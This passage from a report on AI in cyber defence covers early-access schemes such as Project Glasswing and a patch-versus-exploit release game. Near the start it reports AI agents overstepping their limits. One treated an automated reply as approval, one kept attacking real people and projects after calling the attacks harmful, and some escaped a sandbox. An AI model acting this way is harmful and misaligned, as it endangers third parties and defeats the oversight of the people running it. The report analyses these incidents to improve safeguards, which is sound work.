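Astra also handled permission badly. In 82 per cent of runs on those scenarios, it asked at least once whether it could take a particular action, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Asking is useful only if a person answers, so a harness should treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal.

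Souly and colleagues' main doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often discussed this possibility and sometimes gave it as a reason to go ahead. But its reasoning wasn't always sound, and it once called a 64-character string fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

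### Does it help to tell an agent that the target is real?

AISI and Anthropic returned to the July incident in October. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the record of the original run, and it began the attack 83 per cent of the time. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models were off. The difference between the models suggests that the situation alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

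AISI also edited the agent's summary of its work so far to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always erred towards continuing.

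Correcting the facts didn't help with Mythos 5, but clarifying the rules helped a lot with Astra. The models and tests were different, so this doesn't prove that clarifying rules works better than correcting facts. Testing both changes on both models would be a simple way to find out.

Training an agent to stay in scope may also make it less useful. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't stay within its scope and authorisation well enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model in scope and stopping it from giving up too easily when a task gets difficult, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests of whether models behave as intended. So there is little sign that agents' restraint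 is improving as quickly as their ability to attack.

### Enforcing scope from outside

Owners can keep an agent within scope without relying on the model. An agent that repairs one clinic's website needs to reach only that website, a test copy and perhaps a store of approved software. A firewall can block everything else, and a separate program can check each action before the agent takes it. If such controls stopped 95 per cent of attempts to leave scope, whatever the agent's instructions, Astra's rate would fall from 8 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

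After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made first: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each run, and new checks on how it designs tests. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful to defenders, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't look up a new flaw or download a tool nobody expected it to need.

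AISI warns that controls such as sandboxes and monitoring could also become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped through a flaw in such a control, so the controls around a defending agent need the same testing and patching as the network it protects.

Organisations could learn from one another's failures if they recorded them in the same way. On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices covering "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent seriously exceeds its task or escapes oversight without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that reports should also cover near misses, and state what the agent's task was, which boundary it crossed and what stopped it. The incident in July, when the maintainer refused the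 malicious code, would count as a near miss, and a record of it could help other maintainers recognise the next attempt.

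## Giving defenders access first

Even a well-designed agent gives defenders no lead if attackers get something equally good on the same day. Developers can try to create a lead through differential access, which means shaping who gets an AI capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Besides refusing access to criminals, they have to find the defenders who could do most with the model and help those who lack the staff or money to use it.

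### Promote, manage or deny

How much a developer should restrict a model depends on how much harm it could do. If the model is fairly weak, the developer can promote access by releasing it openly and offering defenders credits, early trials or technical help. The developer can do the same with a model that is no better than existing open-weight ones, since restricting it would hold back defenders without slowing attackers.

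The developer of a stronger model can check who its users are and give them different amounts of freedom. The maker of a widely used operating system might get the model with almost no safeguards. A small security company might be allowed to use it to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan a whole attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version.

The strictest approach is to deny access by default, which suits a model that would let a small criminal gang attack like a well-funded state. Only a few people would use such a model directly, but the developer could run it on behalf of others. For example, the developer could use the model to imitate a state's attack on a power company's network and tell the company which weaknesses it found. But the company would have to let the developer into sensitive systems. If a government ran the service, the company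 might also worry that officials would keep some flaws secret so their own spies could use them.

Developers should base a model's access restrictions on its most dangerous ability. If a model detects intruders about as well as an apprentice but writes exploits as well as a state's experts, its restrictions should match its skill at writing exploits.

The developer then has to choose which defenders get access, considering how many people depend on each one and whether it could use the model safely. Operating-system makers and large cloud companies do well on both counts, so they usually come first. Water and power companies matter just as much, but many have old equipment and few specialists, so access alone does little for them. Giving the model to the firms that supply their security products may help more. Few people depend directly on an independent researcher, but a good one can find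 flaws in software that millions use.

Suppose an AI developer wants independent researchers to check open-source software. Most users get a version of its model with a classifier that blocks requests for exploits. A researcher who needs exploits applies for more access, proves who they are and agrees to detailed logging. They have to pass two-factor authentication again each time they use the extra abilities. If the logs show a strange login or a sudden burst of requests, the developer can suspend the account.

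A scheme like this could reach tens of thousands of skilled people, but the conditions would put some of them off. A researcher who tests a client's software may have promised to keep the code secret, and the model's developer could see it in the logs. The developer may fear lawsuits if a researcher misuses the model. Governments could reduce that fear by giving legal protection to developers who follow agreed safeguards.

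### Chosen partners or verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried different versions of managed access. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 it announced twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Mosk reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

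OpenAI began by tying access to the user's identity. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger basic safeguards for everyone and a trial of wider access for defenders. By April, the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

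| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic selects | People and teams that OpenAI verifies |
| Scale in April 2026 | 12 launch partners and more than 40 others | Expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| Independent researchers | No access | Eligible if verified |
| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | Creates many accounts that someone could steal or misuse |

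The same month, OpenAI argued in a published action plan against limiting advanced models to a small group of approved organisations. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the plan would extend the programme to federal, state and local government, to companies that protect many customers, and to smaller infrastructure providers.

Security vendors are probably the best way to reach the smallest organisations. A clinic can benefit from a model by buying a security product that uses it, without applying for access or learning to run an agent. From June, vendors in an OpenAI partner programme could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products they sell (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). OpenAI opened the programme to more firms in August (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

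Wider access also gives attackers more ways to reach the model. Suppose each user has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a criminal use their account. With 50 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 40 per cent, and with 2,000 users the developer could expect about 20 cases a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the developer notices each case and how much damage the attacker could do in the meantime.

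### A race between a patch and an exploit

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to study when an AI company should release a new model. In their game, the company first chooses whether to release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders for a fixed period before attackers get it, or withhold it from both sides. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more flaws, knowing what the company chose.

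To protect users, the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each player attempts one step per round. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds, and any other attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also try to derive an exploit from it without having found the flaw independently.

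Suppose there is one flaw and a player succeeds at each uncertain step with probability *k* per round. Each of these steps then takes 1/*k* rounds on average. Leaving aside the attacker's option of studying the patch:

average rounds to ship a patch = 3/*k* + 1

average rounds to hold a working exploit = 2/*k*

| Defender's *k* | Attacker's *k* | Patch ships after | Exploit ready after | Who finishes first |
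|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 rounds | 4 rounds | Attacker, by 3 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | Attacker, by 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.3 rounds | 6.7 rounds | Defender, by 2.3 rounds |

When both sides improve from 0.5 to 1, the attacker's lead shrinks but doesn't disappear, because the defender still has two extra steps. The defender finishes first only if its model is sufficiently better than the attacker's.

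Machines also remain vulnerable after the patch is released. Landolt and colleagues assume that 11 per cent of machines get the patch in each round, so full protection takes about nine rounds. They treat a round as a week and base the rate on industry figures, which put the average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days. In the game, a better AI model doesn't speed up this stage. In the last row of the table, only about a quarter of machines have the patch when the attacker's exploit is ready.

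### Why equal progress doesn't rescue defenders here

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal growth on both sides eventually helps defenders because a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, even if the attacker found it first. In the release game, attackers still do damage even when both sides can find every flaw, because attackers have fewer steps to complete and finish them before most machines have the patch.

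Each model fits some flaws better than others. If a bug has sat unnoticed in an old program for twenty years, the defender who finds it may not be racing anyone. A patch can then reach most users before any attacker looks there, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful conclusion is more likely to hold. The release game better describes new code that both sides scan on release day. A vendor can avoid that race by scanning the code before release, which gives it a head start without any help from an AI company.

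### What the calibrated game recommends

The game needs a success rate for each step, but nobody has measured these rates directly. Landolt and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published tests of AI models. The simulated panel estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 14 per cent chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit in a given week, and that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 26 per cent chance. The estimated success rate for writing a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 per cent.

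Putting the panel's average rates into the same simple calculation gives:

| Model used by defender | Model used by attacker | Patch ships after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

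On these figures, defenders weren't behind attackers while models were poor at writing exploits, even though defenders had more steps to complete. They fell behind as models got better at writing exploits. Early access to Mythos Preview would put defenders slightly ahead again.

The full game lasts 48 weeks and includes attacks based on published patches. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. A loss of 1 equals a week's damage from an exploit that works on every machine. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers have only Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

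When the game involves two flaws, the company's best choice is to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers. That reduces losses by 3.48 compared with releasing it to everyone at once. Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random in a game involving one flaw. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of trials for each new model.

The length of the head start is much less certain. The calculated best length is 24 weeks with two flaws but 12 with one, and the calculation becomes impractical with more than three, whereas Glasswing's members were dealing with thousands. The best length also depends on what the delay costs the AI company. There is no public figure for this, so the researchers chose a cost at which neither a very short nor a very long delay was best. The panel's five members were also characters played by one model,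 so they may share the same mistakes, and the true uncertainty could be much greater than their disagreements suggest.

The game is still useful for deciding what to improve. The success rates for testing and writing patches affected the defender's losses most, so better tools for these jobs would help even without a head start. Attackers also stopped relying on published patches once the defender could install them on every machine within about 16 days.

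### What early access did at thirteen firms

Project Glasswing provides evidence from real software. Mosk studied 13 firms with early access, the twelve launch partners and IBM, from October 2025 to September 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from using any of its models. The basic calculation was:

effect of access = proportional change at Glasswing firms − proportional change at comparison firms

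This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as the Glasswing firms' much larger size. Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures then rose by about 120 per cent, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times.

Mythos Preview helped with flaws that are easy for a machine to confirm, such as memory errors that crash a program, and with flaws that require an understanding of the software, such as missing permission checks. Disclosures of both kinds rose about equally.

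Credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. This is the strongest evidence that the model helped, since these teams had direct access to it. But this increase accounts for only a third of the total rise, or two fifths if the teams also made the uncredited finds. Reports from outside researchers, who had only public models, roughly tripled. Some of the total rise may therefore have come from better public models, or from more people looking for flaws in these firms' products.

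Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were just as likely to stay active. Other companies may therefore have gained from Glasswing without joining it.

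This shift was small in absolute terms. Even among researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing firms' code, it came to about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Their reports on this code may also have been declining before the launch. But so many newcomers arrived that the Glasswing firms received more outside reports than before.

### Did attackers benefit from the extra disclosures?

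Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws after the launch, while the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same, even though publishing more flaws could have helped attackers find unpatched machines. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. With more flaws disclosed, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

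Most of the fall was in zero-days. Their share fell by about 70 per cent, but their number didn't change, so there is no sign yet that the firms are finding zero-days before attackers can use them. That would take time to show, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer before Glasswing began. A fall in the number of zero-days during 2027 would be much better evidence that early access left attackers with fewer flaws to use.

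Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The fall relative to Chinese firms was statistically significant over one month but not over three, while the fall relative to large firms elsewhere was significant over three months but not over one. Because exploited flaws are so rare, the study can rule out a doubling of their number but not a moderate rise or fall.

The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here, because investigators notice attacks on those firms' products much later. For flaws that attackers used, the first evidence of an attack typically came 175 days after publication for Chinese firms and on the day of publication for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products.

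### Other explanations for the rise

Anthropic chose large American firms with strong security teams, which might have disclosed more flaws in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no clear difference in trend before the firms got access, and no effect when the analysis assumed that Glasswing had started a year earlier. These checks make it unlikely that the firms were continuing an existing trend, but they can't rule out another change that began at about the same time.

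The choice of comparison group matters a great deal.

| Comparison group | Period ends | Rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures, relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 large or well-known Chinese technology firms | September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | May 2026 | About 40% |

The 26 non-Chinese firms are security vendors, software and chip companies, and banks. They are a better match in one respect, because they could use public American models that Chinese firms couldn't. But the 40 per cent estimate is less precise, and it covers only the first two months after the launch because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The rise relative to Chinese firms was larger in later months. The effect could therefore be well below a doubling, though it is unlikely to be zero.

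Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and there are limits on sharing details abroad. These rules help explain why Chinese firms publish fewer flaws, but a constant difference doesn't affect the comparison. A secret tightening of the rules in April 2026 would affect it, but Mosk found no sign of one, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch.

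The typical delay between the Glasswing firms reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. This is evidence against another possibility, that the firms were suddenly releasing reports of old flaws they had known about for months, which should have lengthened the delay. It doesn't prove that they repaired the flaws quickly, because a firm may wait until a patch is ready before reserving the identifier.

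### Fast repairs and a growing backlog

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed down repairs. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that tells vendors about flaws and records when they fix them. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also kept pace with the Glasswing firms' disclosures, typically shipping a fix within a day of publication.

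This may seem to conflict with the open-source backlog, where maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by November. One reason is that Glasswing's launch partners are mostly large companies with paid security teams, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Another is that Mosk's measures cover only flaws that someone has already fixed or published, so they could stay steady while the backlog of other flaws grew.

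The Glasswing firms also seem to have a backlog. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to publish 10,000 flaws, even if they found no more. The firms' repair teams may therefore be working as fast as ever on the flaws that reach them, while far more are still waiting to be dealt with.

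The study also doesn't show whether customers installed the patches. The evidence suggests that early access helped large vendors find and repair more flaws without an obvious rise in attacks, but it doesn't show how much safer their customers became.

### How long the head start lasts

A competing company can end defenders' head start by releasing a similarly capable model long before attackers get the original. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and GPT-5.5 soon completed the same simulated company break-in as Mythos Preview. It was still weaker at some tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, it scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to Mosk. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the company also limited high-risk uses in the public version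 and began rolling out a separate model for defenders in May. But if a rival releases an equally capable model without good safeguards, defenders lose most of the benefit of a long head start.

Open-weight models set a later limit on defenders' head start. AISI estimated in July that the best ones are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If so, counting from the launch of Glasswing, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. The 24 weeks recommended in the release game would have ended on 22 September, in the middle of that range.

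The lag may be longer for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance than usual. GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models, came out two months after Glasswing began and scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench. Developers therefore can't use an average lag to predict exactly when attackers will catch up with a particular model. They would do better to test each new open-weight model and reconsider their restrictions when one comes close to the restricted model.

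Even a seven-month head start is too short for some users. Suppose a vendor finds a flaw on the first day and releases a patch 30 days later. Users then have between three and six months to install it before attackers have an equally good model. A browser that updates itself needs only a day or two. A hospital that takes 471 days to install the patch will still be exposed for more than nine months after even a seven-month head start ends. In the meantime, attackers can also study the patch with the models they already have.

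Theft could end the head start at any time. If someone steals a partner's account, they can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account. If they copy the model's parameters, they can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. Every organisation with access becomes a more valuable target, so developers have to consider partners' security as well as their usefulness. Developers can lower the risk of losing the parameters by keeping the model on their own computers and giving partners only remote access.

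Developers could also give defenders a new head start with each model. This might keep defenders with access about one generation ahead, but it would leave everyone else permanently behind. Landolt and colleagues studied only one release, so their results don't show whether repeated head starts would keep working once attackers learned to expect them.

### Excluding countries

Anthropic's rules exclude companies in China and Russia, or with majority owners there. This also affects people elsewhere who use those companies' products. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers hijack in large numbers. Leaving more flaws in these devices harms their owners and the organisations that attackers then target through them.

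The strongest argument for the exclusion is that a foreign government could turn a defensive tool into a weapon. In China, a company that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw would have to tell the government within two days, usually well before a patch was ready. Anthropic would have little way of checking how the government used that information.

Developers could scan widely used Chinese products themselves and send the makers a report with a tested patch. That would keep the model from the Chinese government. Officials would still learn of each flaw, but the patch would shorten the time they had to exploit it. Excluded countries may also respond by building their own defensive models, which would make any advantage from the restriction temporary.

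### Private gatekeepers

Differential access also lets an AI company decide whose software becomes safer first. Its partners may gain an edge over their competitors, and the company may favour organisations that are good customers. Mosk compares Glasswing's restrictions to an export control, except that a private firm set them. Rejected organisations have no obvious way to appeal.

Selecting partners also leaves out people who find many of the flaws. In Mosk's data, individual researchers found just over half of the flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, and a programme for large companies excludes most of these researchers. OpenAI's approach is better on this point, but the company still sets the rules, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym may not want to prove who they are.

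The case for letting the developer choose who gets access first is that it knows the model best and can act quickly. A government process might take longer than the head start. Governments could also have reasons to delay access, since their spies use software flaws too. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to choose the first partners but publish its criteria, give reasons for rejections and let an outside body review them. It could also set a date by which other defenders can apply. This would limit favouritism without delaying the first repairs.

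### The case for open release

Some security researchers oppose any restriction on access. Their field has long relied on openness, which lets more people check code and improve tools. States and well-funded criminals may also steal a restricted model, or build one as good, while ordinary defenders go without. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model after its break-in, which supports part of this argument.

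But open release gives everyone the model on the same day, and the defenders who most need help are the least able to use it quickly. A criminal can start searching for vulnerabilities that afternoon, while a water company may first have to hire someone, get approval and test the model on a copy of its systems. The developer also can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

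The case for openness is strongest when attackers already have something just as good. Restrictions then give defenders no lead, and they keep useful tools from small organisations and independent researchers. For a model that is well ahead of the alternatives, a limited period of early access for defenders seems better than releasing it immediately or keeping it secret. The developer should use that period to get patches installed as well as written, since attackers who catch up can still exploit a flaw if users haven't installed the fix.
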